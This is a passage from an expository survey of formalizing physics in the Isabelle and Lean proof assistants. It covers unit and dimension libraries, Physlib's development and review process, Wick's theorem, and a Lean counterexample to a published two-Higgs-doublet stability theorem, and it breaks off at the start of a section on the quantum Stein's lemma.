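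A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' models underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. Each error was small, but the firings were 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators had expected, because sunlight exerted a turning force on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array. After the last course correction, the navigators planned for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Engineers later repeated the calculation with the right units and got 57 kilometres, which was below the minimum survivable altitude of 80 kilometres.

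A program that checked only dimensions would not have caught NASA's missing conversion factor of 4.45, because impulse has the exponents [1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0] in both newton-seconds and pound-force seconds. The Isabelle library could have distinguished them if someone had labelled one impulse as imperial and the other as SI. The library's imperial pound is a mass, so a user would first have to define the pound-force as the weight of one pound under standard gravity, which is 10.72 pound-yards per second squared. Converting a pound-yard per second to SI multiplies by 0.9144 for the length and 0.4536 for the mass, or 0.4148 overall. One pound-force second therefore equals 10.72 × 0.4148, or 4.45, newton-seconds.

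It is less clear whether types would have saved the spacecraft. The mistake passed from one program to another through a file of numbers, and a program's types are lost when it writes numbers to a file. Navigators who trusted the documentation would have labelled the incoming figures as newton-seconds, and every later check would have passed. Unit types in the software that wrote the file might have exposed the error, if its programmers had labelled the thruster data correctly. In a later safety message, NASA (2009) blames a verification process that did not confirm that the software met its requirements. During the flight, estimates based on Doppler data alone had also kept placing the trajectory closer to the planet, and nobody resolved the discrepancy.

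Such errors are still common. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) cites a study that found unit inconsistencies in 11 per cent of 213 open-source robotics systems. Another study found an equation in a weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. A dimension check would miss this error too, because grams and micrograms are both units of mass.

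### Units in Lean

A Lean type can include the exponents of a physical dimension, and Tyler Josephson's group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, has used this in a library for science and engineering. *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) defines a dimension as a function that assigns an exponent to each base dimension. Users choose the base dimensions, so an economist could add currency. A physical variable is a number whose type includes its dimension, and two variables can be added only if their dimensions are the same.

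Dependent types reduce the problem of L·T⁻¹·T but don't remove it. Lean automatically treats two types as the same only when unfolding their definitions makes them match. When Bobbin and colleagues wrote F = ma, Lean reported an error because the dimension of force could be proved equal to that of mass times acceleration, but was not equal *by definition*. They solved this with a cast, written as an upward arrow, which runs a tactic to find the proof. The tactic succeeded in every case they tried. Isabelle's `dnorm` can return zero when dimensions don't match, whereas Lean rejects the cast expression unless there is a proof that they agree.

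The type does not record the unit system, however, so pound-force seconds and newton-seconds would have the same type. The library relies on users to build quantities from named units instead of entering bare numbers. Bobbin and colleagues store the metre as the number 1 but the second as 9,192,631,770, the number of oscillations of caesium that define it, so the stored value for a speed of one metre per second is about 10⁻¹⁰. Calculations with named units are correct, but a user who entered 1 to mean one metre per second would be wrong by a factor of about nine billion.

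Other Lean users have tried different designs. In May 2025, Walck (2025) asked on a forum, in *physical units*, whether anyone was working on SI units in Lean. Two months later, Terence Tao replied with an implementation written "for fun". The framework, documented in *Analysis.Misc.UnitsSystem*, has a separate type of scalars for each dimension and a larger type, `Formal`, that contains them all. One metre plus one second is legal in `Formal`, much as x + y² is a legal polynomial, but the sum isn't a scalar of any single dimension. Lean's ordinary algebra tactics work in `Formal`, so T⁻¹ cancels T without a cast. *Lean units*, a library aimed first at engineers, lets users label a quantity with a unit for calculation or only with a dimension for proof, though the part for proofs is unfinished.

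The shared library Physlib has a fixed set of dimensions and a predicate, `HasDimension`. It treats a quantity as a function from choices of units to numbers, and requires the number to change by the right factor when the units change. For a length, going from metres to centimetres must multiply the number by 100. Physlib therefore defines a dimension by how quantities change with the units, while the other libraries use only a label.

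### Does the law depend on the units?

A law of physics should hold whichever units people use. Dimensional consistency is supposed to guarantee this, but someone has to prove that it does.

Foster and Wolff prove that, in their library, converting a sum gives the sum of the converted terms, and that the same holds for differences, products and inverses. A user can combine these lemmas to show that a particular algebraic law survives a change of units, as in the example with dynes and centimetres. No single theorem could cover every formula, because the library also has a function that extracts the bare number from a quantity. Isabelle rejects one metre plus one second, but it accepts the sum of their extracted numbers and can prove that it equals 2. Bobbin and colleagues describe physical variables as independent of the choice of units, but their paper states no theorem saying so, and their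 variables also have a field that gives the bare number. Physlib's definition lets a user state, and try to prove, that a particular law is independent of units.

Allen defines a small programming language with units rather than adding units to Lean itself. Because the language is restricted, Allen can use Lean to prove general theorems about every program in it. The first theorem covers programs that contain no conversions and no fixed amounts of any unit. Changing the units of such a program's inputs changes its output by exactly the factor that the output's type prescribes. For example, in a program that computes ½mv², changing metres to centimetres multiplies v by 100 and the result by 10,000, as the exponent 2 on length requires. If both sides of an equation are programs of this kind and have the same type, they change by the same factor, so the equation remains true.

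The ban on fixed amounts is necessary because a number written into a program doesn't change when the units do. A program that adds one metre to its input returns 6 for an input of 5 metres. If the input is given as 500 centimetres, the program still adds 1 and returns 501 instead of 600. In a law such as E = mc², the speed of light therefore has to be an input with the type of a speed, not a number written into the formula.

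Conversions weaken the theorem because the factor for turning metres into feet, about 3.28, becomes wrong if the metre changes and the foot does not. Allen proves that programs with conversions are still independent of the units as long as all units of a dimension change by the same factor, and that this condition cannot be relaxed. For some programs, a verified procedure can certify more. For example, converting metres to feet and back gives the same answer even if the factor is wrong. A separate check compares the declared factors. If a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and someone mistypes the yard as 0.9 metres, the checker computes 3 × 0.3048 / 0.9 as 1.016 instead of 1 and rejects the declarations.

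This is the strongest result of its kind among these projects, but it applies to a deliberately small language. The language has scalars, vectors and matrices but no recursion, and a physical law written as a differential equation is not a program in it.

### Errors that type-check

A proof assistant can accept a wrong definition of a unit. The February 2026 edition of Foster and Wolff's library defines a degree as 2π/180 radians, twice its true size, and an imperial ounce as a twelfth of a pound instead of a sixteenth. Both definitions have the right dimensions, so type checking cannot reveal the mistakes. The library also defines the type `Acceleration` as L·T⁻¹, which is the dimension of velocity, and an acre as 4,840 cubic yards, which is a volume. Isabelle accepts these two definitions, and they would cause trouble only when someone used them with a correct force or area. The 2023 paper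 defines the degree and acceleration correctly, so reading it would not reveal those two errors in the code.

The Lean library has a similar error in the Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature to energy. The code that Bobbin and colleagues print omits the kilogram from both the constant's type and its value. Because the two agree, Lean accepts the definition, but multiplying the constant by a temperature then gives a velocity squared instead of an energy. The remedy, as with kinetic energy, is to prove relations between definitions. For example, Foster and Wolff prove that a farad is a coulomb per volt, and the proof would have failed if they had put the kilogram in the wrong place. A theorem that a full turn is 2π radians would have exposed the faulty definition of the degree.

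The system of dimensions itself does not distinguish some quantities. Torque, the turning effect of a force, is force times distance, and so is energy. A torque of 30 newton-metres and an energy of 30 joules therefore satisfy ≅ in the Isabelle library, although nobody would want to add them. This is because angles count as pure numbers. The work done by a torque is the torque times the angle turned, so if angle had a dimension, torque would be energy per angle. Foster and Wolff mention proposals for such a dimension but follow the SI as it stands. The gray and the sievert are a more worrying pair. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue, and the sievert adjusts this for the biological harm that the type of radiation does. In the library both are metre² · second⁻², so Isabelle allows them to be added.

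Correct units do not make a law true, either. Bobbin and colleagues apply their library to the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy of two molecules at a distance r:

V = 4ε((σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶)

Here ε is an energy and σ is a length. Lean confirms that V is an energy, and Bobbin and colleagues prove that it is zero when r = σ and derive the force. But any power of σ/r is a pure number, so the dimensions would still be right with 10 in place of 12. The energy would also still be zero at r = σ, though the force between the molecules would be different. Similarly, the Newtonian formula for kinetic energy has the right units even for particles moving too fast for it to hold.

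## Physlib, a shared physics library in Lean

The Lean libraries of units each define dimensions differently, so a theorem about energy in one can't be used in another. Mathematicians mostly avoid this problem by adding their results to Mathlib. Physlib is meant to serve the same purpose for physics. Its contributors try to agree on a definition of each physical object, such as the electromagnetic potential, and then reuse it.

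### From HepLean to Physlib

Joseph Tooby-Smith, then at Cornell University, started the library in 2024 as HepLean, after the usual abbreviation for high-energy physics. *HepLean* (Tooby-Smith, 2024) describes its first contents, all from particle physics. One part concerns the CKM matrix, a 3 × 3 table of complex numbers that describes how the weak force changes one type of quark into another. The library defines a CKM matrix simply as a 3 × 3 unitary matrix, and most of the work went into proving theorems about it. Two CKM matrices are equivalent, meaning they describe the same physics, if they differ only by phase shifts of the quarks. Tooby-Smith proved that every CKM matrix is equivalent to one in a standard form with four real parameters.

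In a forum thread, Tooby-Smith (2024) explained that the paper speaks of "digitalising" physics because "formal" already means something else to most high-energy physicists. In another thread in January 2025, Tooby-Smith (2025) regretted that the "hep" in HepLean sounded restrictive, since the library's scope also included general relativity and classical mechanics. HepLean became PhysLean later that year.

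In February 2026, Tooby-Smith announced in *PhysLean moving again* (2026) that PhysLean would merge with Lean-QuantumInfo, a quantum information library run by Alex Meiburg. The merged library has been called Physlib since March, according to Physlib's *Quantum Information in Lean*. (The benchmark *Lean4Physics* comes with a different library, also named PhysLib.) One forum user objected that separate libraries would be more modular, as in Python, where scikit-learn builds on scipy without being part of it. Meiburg replied that Mathlib had succeeded because it was not modular. Physlib's front page still describes the two halves as essentially disjoint.

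In slides for a talk in November 2026, titled *Physlib*, Tooby-Smith (2026) counted 154,125 lines of Lean in 619 files, over 7,900 theorems and lemmas, and 120 contributors. Mathlib has about 37 times as many theorems. The line count leaves out the quantum information half, and the coverage of the rest is very uneven:

| Area | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Relativity | 27,545 |
| Quantum field theory | 20,162 |
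| Particle physics | 19,104 |
| Quantum mechanics | 13,057 |
| Classical mechanics | 11,784 |
| Electromagnetism | 9,442 |
| Statistical mechanics | 2,449 |
| Fluid dynamics | 1,361 |
| Thermodynamics | 432 |
| Optics | 48 |

The top three areas make up 43 per cent of the code, which fits the library's origins in particle physics. Optics was among the first parts of physics to be formalized, but that work is in HOL Light, and Lean users cannot import it directly. Line counts are a poor guide to how much physics an area covers, because some short statements need a lot of preparatory work. Wick's theorem alone took 929 lemmas, which would be about an eighth of the present total if they are all still in the library.

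### Index notation

Physicists write most of relativity with indices. In the expression A^μ B_μ, the repeated index μ stands for a sum over time and the three directions of space:

A⁰B₀ + A¹B₁ + A²B₂ + A³B₃.

This operation, a contraction, requires one upper and one lower index. Suppose an event happens five years from now and three light-years away, so that its coordinates with upper indices are (5, 3, 0, 0). Its coordinates are (4, 0, 0, 0) for a second observer, who leaves here now and travels towards it at three fifths of the speed of light. In a common convention, lowering the index changes the sign of the spatial components, which gives (5, −3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0). Contracting upper with lower gives 25 − 9 = 16 for the first observer and 16 for the second. Multiplying upper by upper gives 34 for the first and 16 for the second, so that sum depends on the observer and can't appear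 in a law of nature.

Tooby-Smith (2024), in *Formalization of physics index notation in Lean 4*, uses types to enforce the rule for which indices can be contracted. Each index of a tensor has a "colour", a label for how its components change from one observer to another. Ordinary four-vectors need the colours up and down, and the spinors that describe particles such as electrons need four more. A function τ sends each colour to its dual, the only colour it can contract with, so τ(up) = down and τ(down) = up. Anyone defining a new family of tensors must supply the contraction for each dual pair and prove that a change of observer does not affect the result. That proof then covers every later contraction of the pair.

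To multiply two tensors and contract an index, a user types something close to what a physicist would write on paper:

```
{T | μ ν ⊗ T2 | ν σ}ᵀ
```

Nothing here marks an index as upper or lower, because the types of T and T2 already contain that information. Lean translates the line into a "tensor tree", which records the operations in order:

```
contr 1 1 rfl (prod (tensorNode T) (tensorNode T2))
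```

The innermost parts are the two tensors. `prod` multiplies them, giving a tensor with four indices at positions 0 to 3, and `contr` contracts the two called ν, at positions 1 and 2. The first 1 in the code is the position of the first ν. The second 1 is the position of the second ν once the first is removed and the later indices shift down by one. This numbering makes it impossible to contract an index with itself. `rfl` proves that the two colours are dual. If both indices are up, the proof fails and Lean reports an error, much as it rejects the sum of a metre and a second.

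Another function turns the tree into the tensor itself. Lean keeps the tree because the tensor alone doesn't preserve the structure of the expression that produced it. A user can replace one branch of the tree with another that gives the same tensor without changing the value of the whole. Proofs about tensors consist largely of such replacements and can be laborious. For example, if swapping the indices of A changes its sign and swapping those of S does nothing, then A^μν S_μν equals minus itself. On paper, one can prove this in a line by swapping the indices on both tensors and renaming them. Tooby-Smith's proof in Lean has twelve rewriting steps, most of which keep track of where each index has gone.

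The kernel checks the tree but not the program that produces it from the line the user types. For example, in T_μν + T_νμ, the program must insert a step that swaps the indices of the second term. If a bug made it omit that step, and both indices had the same colour, the tree would still be well formed but would mean 2T, and the kernel would accept theorems about it. A user could discover the error by inspecting the tree or by failing to prove something that should be true.

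### Wick's theorem

In quantum field theory, a field assigns each point of spacetime an operator that can create or annihilate a particle. To predict the outcome of a collision, physicists calculate the average value, in empty space, of long products of these operators in time order, with the latest on the left. These averages are hard to calculate directly. But when a product is in normal order, with every creation operator to the left of every annihilation operator, its average is zero because empty space contains nothing to annihilate.

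Wick's theorem converts time order into normal order, with a correction for each way of pairing up some of the fields. Write T for time order, N for normal order and C01 for the contraction of fields 0 and 1, which here means the correction for that pair. For four bosonic fields, such as those of photons, the theorem says:

```
T(φ0 φ1 φ2 φ3) = N(φ0 φ1 φ2 φ3)
    + C01 N(φ2 φ3) + C02 N(φ1 φ3) + C03 N(φ1 φ2)
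    + C12 N(φ0 φ3) + C13 N(φ0 φ2) + C23 N(φ0 φ1)
    + C01 C23 + C02 C13 + C03 C12
```

In empty space only the last three terms are nonzero, since every other term contains a normal-ordered product. Each remaining factor corresponds to a line between two points in a Feynman diagram. For fermions, such as electrons, exchanging two neighbouring fields changes the sign. The term C02 C13 is then negative, because moving φ2 next to φ0 takes one exchange, with φ1. C03 C12 stays positive, because moving φ3 next to φ0 takes two exchanges.

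In *Digitalizing Wick's theorem*, Tooby-Smith (2025) represents each way of pairing the fields as a finite set of disjoint pairs of positions. The term C02 C13 comes from {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}, and the term without corrections comes from the empty set. These sets depend only on the number of fields, so Lean can list them. There are 10 for four fields and 76 for six.

The proof adds one field at a time. It takes the latest field out of the product, applies the theorem to the rest, then puts the field back, either leaving it unpaired or pairing it with a field that is still free. For example, three fields have four possible sets of pairs: the empty set and three sets with a single pair. A fourth field has four options if the others are all free, and two options in each of the three cases where only one is free, which makes 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 sets. Keeping track of signs takes up a considerable part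 of the full proof.

Textbooks usually state the theorem for operators on a Hilbert space, the space of a theory's quantum states. Constructing that space for each theory would have been a large project in itself, so Tooby-Smith started from four conditions on the operators. The conditions use a bracket [a, b], defined as ab + ba if a and b are both fermionic and ab − ba otherwise. The bracket must be zero for two creation operators, for two annihilation operators, and for a bosonic operator with a fermionic one. The fourth condition is that [a, b] commutes with every operator, as a number would. Tooby-Smith proved the theorem in the most general algebra that satisfies these conditions, and it carries over to any other algebra that does.

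The main physical assumption is that brackets behave like numbers. This holds for free fields, whose particles pass through one another without effect, but not in general for interacting fields. To apply the theorem to real collisions, physicists expand the interaction as a series in free fields. Lean does not check this expansion or whether the operators of a particular theory meet the theorem's conditions.

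The code defines the contraction C01 as T(φ0 φ1) − N(φ0 φ1), so Wick's theorem is true by definition for two fields. The theorem has content only for three or more fields, where corrections for pairs are enough and no new ones are needed for triples or quadruples. Tooby-Smith also had to prove that the contraction commutes with everything, and that T and N are well defined, meaning that two equal expressions remain equal after reordering.

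The library includes two further versions. One is for ordinary products, in no special order. The other is for products put in normal order and then in time order, and it omits every term that pairs two fields at the same time. If φ0 and φ1 share one time, and φ2 and φ3 share another, seven of the ten terms remain. The whole development had 193 definitions in 52 files when the paper appeared, and Tooby-Smith intended it as a foundation for formalizing Feynman diagrams.

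### Maxwell's equations from a potential

Most physicists first meet electromagnetism as four equations for the electric and magnetic fields. Physlib has a version that starts further back, from the electromagnetic potential A. Tooby-Smith posted its central theorem in January 2026, in *Leopoldo Sarra*, a forum thread that Loreaux (2026) opened for discussion of a talk. The definitions are the potential, the electric current J, the field strength F (a tensor made from derivatives of A) and the action, a quantity calculated from A and J over all of spacetime. The electric and magnetic fields are components of F by definition. Lean then proves that A is an extremum of the action, so that small changes to A leave the action unchanged to first order, exactly when

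(1/μ₀) ∂_κ F^κν − J^ν = 0.

When ν = 0, this is Gauss's law, which relates electric fields to charges. The other three values of ν give Ampère's law with Maxwell's correction, which relates magnetic fields to currents and to changing electric fields.

The other two Maxwell equations follow from the use of a potential. One of them is that the magnetic field has zero divergence, which means there are no magnetic charges. This is mathematically true of any field that is the curl of a potential. It is also an experimental finding, because searches have found no magnetic charges. If someone found one, the theorem would still be true, but its assumption that the magnetic field is the curl of a potential would no longer describe nature.

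The theorem also assumes that A and J are smooth, which excludes a charge concentrated at a single point. Tooby-Smith reports that the library treats point charges separately, using distributions.

### Where a formalization should start

During the discussion of Sarra's talk, Dominic Steinitz asked at what level to present a theory, since electromagnetism can be presented as Maxwell's equations or as a gauge theory. Physlib's policy is to accept both. Its published requirements rule out tying the library to any one axiomatization, and contributors may start wherever physicists start. They can later connect their results to a deeper theory by proving that it satisfies their assumptions or leads to their equations in some limit.

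Hans Reichenbach made a case for fixing the axioms first in a 1924 passage that Giulini quotes. He argued that axioms condense a theory into a few statements, so anyone judging the theory need only judge those. Thermodynamics suits this approach well, since textbooks already derive much of it from a few numbered laws. In *Formalization of Thermodynamics*, Youjack (2022) announced a Lean project whose main goal was to state the necessary axioms precisely. The project went from the zeroth and first laws to Carnot's theorem and the construction of a temperature scale.

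Tooby-Smith concedes that an axiomatization is arguably the best place to start, but objects that much of physics has no agreed axioms and that a library that required them would have to leave out most of what physicists calculate today. Krippendorf and colleagues add that very general foundations can take a lot of work before anyone reaches the calculation of interest, although assumptions that are too narrow make a result less useful. In *Physics and proof theory*, Woltzenlogel Paleo (2012) also accepts many of the criticisms of axioms. As a remedy, he proposes paying more attention to proofs, because work on foundations has tended to treat a theory as a collection of facts and to neglect how the facts are organized.

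A drawback of a library with many starting points is that people have many more assumptions to judge. Two parts may each be sound yet rest on incompatible assumptions, so nobody can usefully combine them. But a short list of axioms does not guarantee quality. Stannett and Németi needed only a handful for special relativity, and several of those contradicted one another as coded.

Physlib's policy therefore seems reasonable, provided that people later make the connections. Tooby-Smith gives the example of special relativity, for which a library might contain two axiomatizations and the theory that undergraduates learn. Contributors could link each axiomatization to the taught theory without making that theory depend on either. Such a link would also have given the two Isabelle projects the consistency check they lacked.

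Physlib already contains some connections, such as the one from the action to Maxwell's equations, but others were still missing when Tooby-Smith surveyed the library in October 2025. For example, it gave the potential energy of the Higgs field as a formula instead of deriving its form from the symmetries of the Standard Model.

### Reviewing for physical meaning

The state of a qubit and the value of the Higgs field at a point are both pairs of complex numbers, so Lean could treat one as the other. Tooby-Smith recommends giving each its own named type, with documentation of the physics, so that nobody accidentally applies a theorem about the Higgs field to a qubit.

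In *Maintainer team for PhysLean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) called for volunteers to review contributions for physical correctness, readability and style. Applicants needed some experience of Mathlib's review process, either a background in physics or a lot of experience with Mathlib, and independence from their other affiliations. Mathlib's reviewers want very general results, but a contributor to Physlib can prove facts about the particular symmetry group of the Standard Model and leave the general case to someone else.

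Krippendorf and his co-authors distinguish trust by authority, which comes from a reviewer, from trust by reuse, which comes from further theorems like those that would test the formula for kinetic energy. Co-author Leopoldo Sarra pointed to a change in PhysLean in which someone altered a definition and nothing else broke. No theorem in the library had depended on the altered part, so none could have revealed a mistake in it. Sarra suggested letting exercises drive the development, so that every definition gets used.

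### Fast formalizations and a curated library

Sarra, who works at Axiomatic AI, a company that builds AI tools for formalization, said its team had used its own small repository because it could work faster there. Tooby-Smith worried about "competing fiefdoms" with conflicting definitions, but admitted that PhysLean probably looked like one too. Meiburg had seen several standalone physics projects whose authors had no interest in contributing to a shared library, and found duplicated work and poor or incompatible definitions among them.

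By November Tooby-Smith was describing the two activities as complementary. "Fast and furious" formalizations are like small paths through a forest, quick to make but hard for others to follow, and a standard library is like a road. A quick project can establish whether a result, including a new one, is correct without waiting for anyone's approval. Adding the project to the library is harder, because code from an AI system may compile and still duplicate existing lemmas or define an object in a way that suits only one theorem. Krippendorf and colleagues observe that reviewers and maintainers then often spend the time that the author saved.

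The maintainers' workload has grown quickly. When Tooby-Smith set up the team in January 2026, the expected workload was an hour a week or less. In November, 78 proposed changes were open and the library was receiving about five new ones a day, or about five a week for each of the seven maintainers now listed. Some of them are long. Physlib has only volunteers to review them, while Mathlib, which has a similar backlog, can now draw on paid reviewers through an organization called the Mathlib Initiative.

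Existing code also needs maintenance, because new versions of Lean and Mathlib can break it. In *Bumps of PhysLean*, Tooby-Smith (2025) described updating the library about once a month. Smaller weekly updates would each have been easier, but they required a steadier commitment than one person could make.

To handle the many contributions it receives, Physlib has a separate section, PhyslibAlpha, for large or AI-generated work and for formalizations that are not quite finished. Contributions to PhyslibAlpha go through automatic checks and a "one-look" review, in which the reviewer asks whether the content is mainstream physics, looks reasonable (it must be readable and add no axioms) and is in the right place. The maintainers promise to record when an update breaks this code, but not to repair it. PhyslibAlpha builds on the core library, so contributors can use the shared definitions without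 first passing its stricter review.

This arrangement protects the core, but someone still has to do the slower work of turning a quick formalization into a reusable one. Krippendorf and colleagues think that academia gives too little credit for this work. Reviewers and maintainers used to earn recognition for the results they formalized themselves, but AI has made new results easier to produce while leaving the reviewing to people. As one remedy, contributors can already publish signed reports of their work, including reviewing and maintenance, through Physlib's website, *Digitalizing Physics in Lean 4*. It is unclear whether hiring committees will count reviewing as research.

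## Two published results tested in Lean

Most of the physics in Physlib comes from textbooks, whose arguments many readers have already worked through. Research papers get far less scrutiny, so they are a more interesting test of what formalization can find. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) tried to add a standard result on Higgs fields to the library and found that the published theorem was false. In *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) checked the repaired proof of a theorem whose original proof had failed.

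### Two Higgs fields and their energy

The Higgs field has a value at every point of space, and particles such as the electron get their mass by interacting with it. In the Standard Model of particle physics this value is a doublet, a pair of complex numbers. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second doublet and so predicts five Higgs particles instead of one. Physicists study it partly because the simplest supersymmetric theories need two doublets.

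The potential V gives the energy density of the two fields when their values are Φ₁ and Φ₂, and the fields tend to settle where V is lowest. This requires V to be bounded from below, which means that V never drops below some fixed number c, whatever the fields are. Without such a floor the fields could keep growing and releasing energy, and the model would have no stable vacuum. In Lean, the condition is

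```
∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

where `P` contains the 14 real parameters of the potential and `H` is the pair of doublets. The order matters here. There must be a c that works for every `H`.

Two doublets contain eight real numbers, but V depends on only four combinations of them. One is the overall size, K₀ = ‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖². The others form a vector k, which describes how the two fields compare:

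- k₁ = 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂) / K₀
- k₂ = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) / K₀
- k₃ = (‖Φ₁‖² − ‖Φ₂‖²) / K₀

Here Φ₁†Φ₂ is the complex inner product of the doublets. The length of k is at most 1, and every such k comes from some pair of fields.

This description comes from Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, a 2006 paper that became a standard reference. V has a part that is quadratic in the fields and a part that is quartic, and since K₀ is itself quadratic, the potential becomes

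V = K₀ J₂(k) + K₀² J₄(k),

with

J₂(k) = ξ₀ + Σ ξₐkₐ

J₄(k) = η₀₀ + 2 Σ ηₐkₐ + Σ ηₐᵦkₐkᵦ.

The sums run over the three components of k, and the coefficients ξ and η are simple combinations of the 14 parameters. Once k is fixed, V is a quadratic function of K₀ alone.

Maniatis and colleagues concluded that V is bounded from below exactly when the following holds, which Tooby-Smith calls condition C:

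For every k with |k| ≤ 1, either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

They reasoned by fixing a direction k and letting the fields grow. If J₄ is positive, the quartic part eventually dominates and V rises without limit. If J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative, V equals K₀ J₂ and never drops below zero. Condition C requires one of these two cases to hold in every direction, which seems to guarantee that V is bounded below.

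### A potential that passes the test and has no floor

Tooby-Smith's counterexample is

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴.

The first term is K₀k₂. Expanding the square gives ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖² = K₀(1 − k₁), so the second term is K₀²(1 − k₁)². Therefore J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)².

Condition C holds. J₄ is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1. In that case the other components of k must be zero, because k has length at most 1. J₂ is then zero as well, which the condition allows.

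Now take two fields of equal size, with the phase of Φ₂ lagging behind that of Φ₁ by a small angle θ. This corresponds to k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), and the potential is

V = −K₀ sin θ + K₀²(1 − cos θ)².

As a function of K₀ this is a parabola. Its lowest point is at K₀ = sin θ / 2(1 − cos θ)², where V equals −sin²θ / 4(1 − cos θ)², or more simply −cot²(θ/2)/4. For three values of θ, in radians:

| θ | K₀ at the lowest point | Lowest V |
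|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | −99.8 |
| 0.01 | 2,000,000 | −9,999.8 |

V has a lower bound along each straight line outwards, but these bounds decrease without limit as θ shrinks, so no single c lies below them all. At θ = 0, V is zero for fields of any size. To reach ever lower values of V, the fields have to grow and come into phase at the same time.

The mistake is in the order of the quantifiers. Condition C guarantees a lower bound for each k, but stability requires a single lower bound c that holds for every k. The two are easy to confuse in prose, and the phrase "in all possible directions", which the 2006 paper uses here, fits both. Lean does not accept one in place of the other. Proving stability from condition C would require choosing c before knowing k, and no choice works for this potential. Tooby-Smith's formal proof instead takes an arbitrary c and produces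 two fields for which V is less than c.

The corrected condition keeps track of the floors. V is bounded from below exactly when there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k with |k| ≤ 1,

J₄(k) ≥ 0, and if J₂(k) < 0 then J₂(k)² ≤ 4c J₄(k).

The inequality comes from the same parabola. When J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest value of V in direction k is −J₂²/4J₄, which must be at least −c. In the counterexample, J₂² shrinks like θ² while J₄ shrinks like θ⁴/4, so their ratio grows beyond any c.

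Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that the new condition is equivalent to stability. Condition C is still necessary for stability. But the new condition is harder to use than condition C, because it requires finding a c as well as examining every k. According to Tooby-Smith, it is still an open question whether a condition on k alone would be enough.

### How far the error reaches

The 2006 paper distinguished three grades of stability. A potential is stable in the strong sense if J₄ is positive for every k. In the weak sense, J₄ may be zero for some k, but J₂ must be positive there. The marginal case also allows J₂ to be zero.

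The error affects only the marginal case. The allowed vectors k form a solid ball including its surface, and a continuous function on such a ball has a smallest value. In the strong case J₄ therefore has a positive minimum, and the floors can't be arbitrarily low. In the weak case J₂ is positive wherever J₄ vanishes, and by continuity it is still positive nearby, so V cannot be negative there. In the rest of the ball, J₄ again has a positive minimum. In the marginal case J₂ can be zero at a point where J₄ vanishes and negative right next to it, so the continuity argument fails.

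Maniatis and colleagues have since revised the online version of their paper. They thank Tooby-Smith, prove the strong and weak cases, and add a condition of the form J₂² ≤ C·J₄ for the marginal case. They also amend their Theorem 1, which had restated condition C in a more usable form. Tooby-Smith had not formalized that theorem, reasoning that it obviously fails if condition C does.

Few later results are likely to change, because many physicists consider only the quartic part of the potential when they discuss stability, and the paper's conclusions about that part stand. The marginal potentials also lie exactly on the boundary between stable and unstable ones, where quantum corrections could matter more than the theorem did. Maniatis and colleagues analysed the potential classically and note that these corrections will in general modify the conditions for stability.

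The result is still striking because nobody was looking for a mistake. Tooby-Smith describes the project as a "tick-box exercise" and found no sign in the literature that anyone had doubted the theorem in twenty years. People wrote and checked the Lean code without extensive help from AI. The refutation also requires fairly little trust in the translation into Lean. To check it, a reader need only compare the short Lean definitions of the potential and condition C with the paper, then confirm the counterexample by hand.

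### Telling quantum states apart

The generalized quantum Stein's lemma concerns experiments that test whether a source emits particles in the intended quantum state ρ. An experimenter measures n particles together and concludes either "ρ" or "not ρ". Rejecting ρ when the source is working properly is a type-I error, and accepting ρ when the particles are in some other state σ is a type-II error. Quantum states can overlap, so in general no measurement rules out both errors.

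The original quantum Stein's lemma gives the rate at which the best test can reduce type-II errors when the tolerance for type-I errors is fixed at ε. The type-II error falls roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy D(ρ‖σ), a measure of how distinguishable the two states are. The choice of ε does not affect this rate.

Coins are a special case. If ρ gives each outcome probability p and σ gives it probability q, D is the sum of p log(p/q) over the outcomes. For a fair coin tested against one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, D is 0.51, and each extra toss multiplies the error by about 0.6. For a fair coin tested against one with two heads, D is infinite, because a single tail rules out the two-headed coin.

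In the generalized lemma, the alternative is a whole set Sₙ of states for each n, and the test has to cope with the worst of them. In an important application, Sₙ contains the states without entanglement, so the experimenter is testing whether the source produces entanglement. The difficulty is that a state in Sₙ may be correlated across all n particles, so one can't treat each particle as a fresh, independent piece of evidence. The lemma makes three assumptions about the sets:

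- Each Sₙ is convex and compact, so it contains the mixtures and the limits of its members.
- Placing a state from Sₘ beside a state from Sₙ gives a state in Sₘ₊ₙ.
- S₁ contains a state of full rank, for which no measurement outcome is completely impossible.

Write ρ^⊗n for n independent copies of ρ, and β for the smallest worst-case type-II error that any test can achieve when its type-I error is at most ε. Then for every ε strictly between 0 and 1,

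lim −(1/n) log β(ρ^⊗n ‖ Sₙ) = lim (1/n) min D(ρ^⊗n ‖ σ),

where the limits are for large n and the minimum is over all σ in Sₙ. The left side describes what an experimenter can do, and the right side is a formula that mentions no experiment. Physicists used this link to argue that entanglement and similar resources obey a kind of second law, under which one can convert states into one another reversibly at a rate set by a single quantity, much as entropy governs ideal heat engines.

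### The gap and its repair

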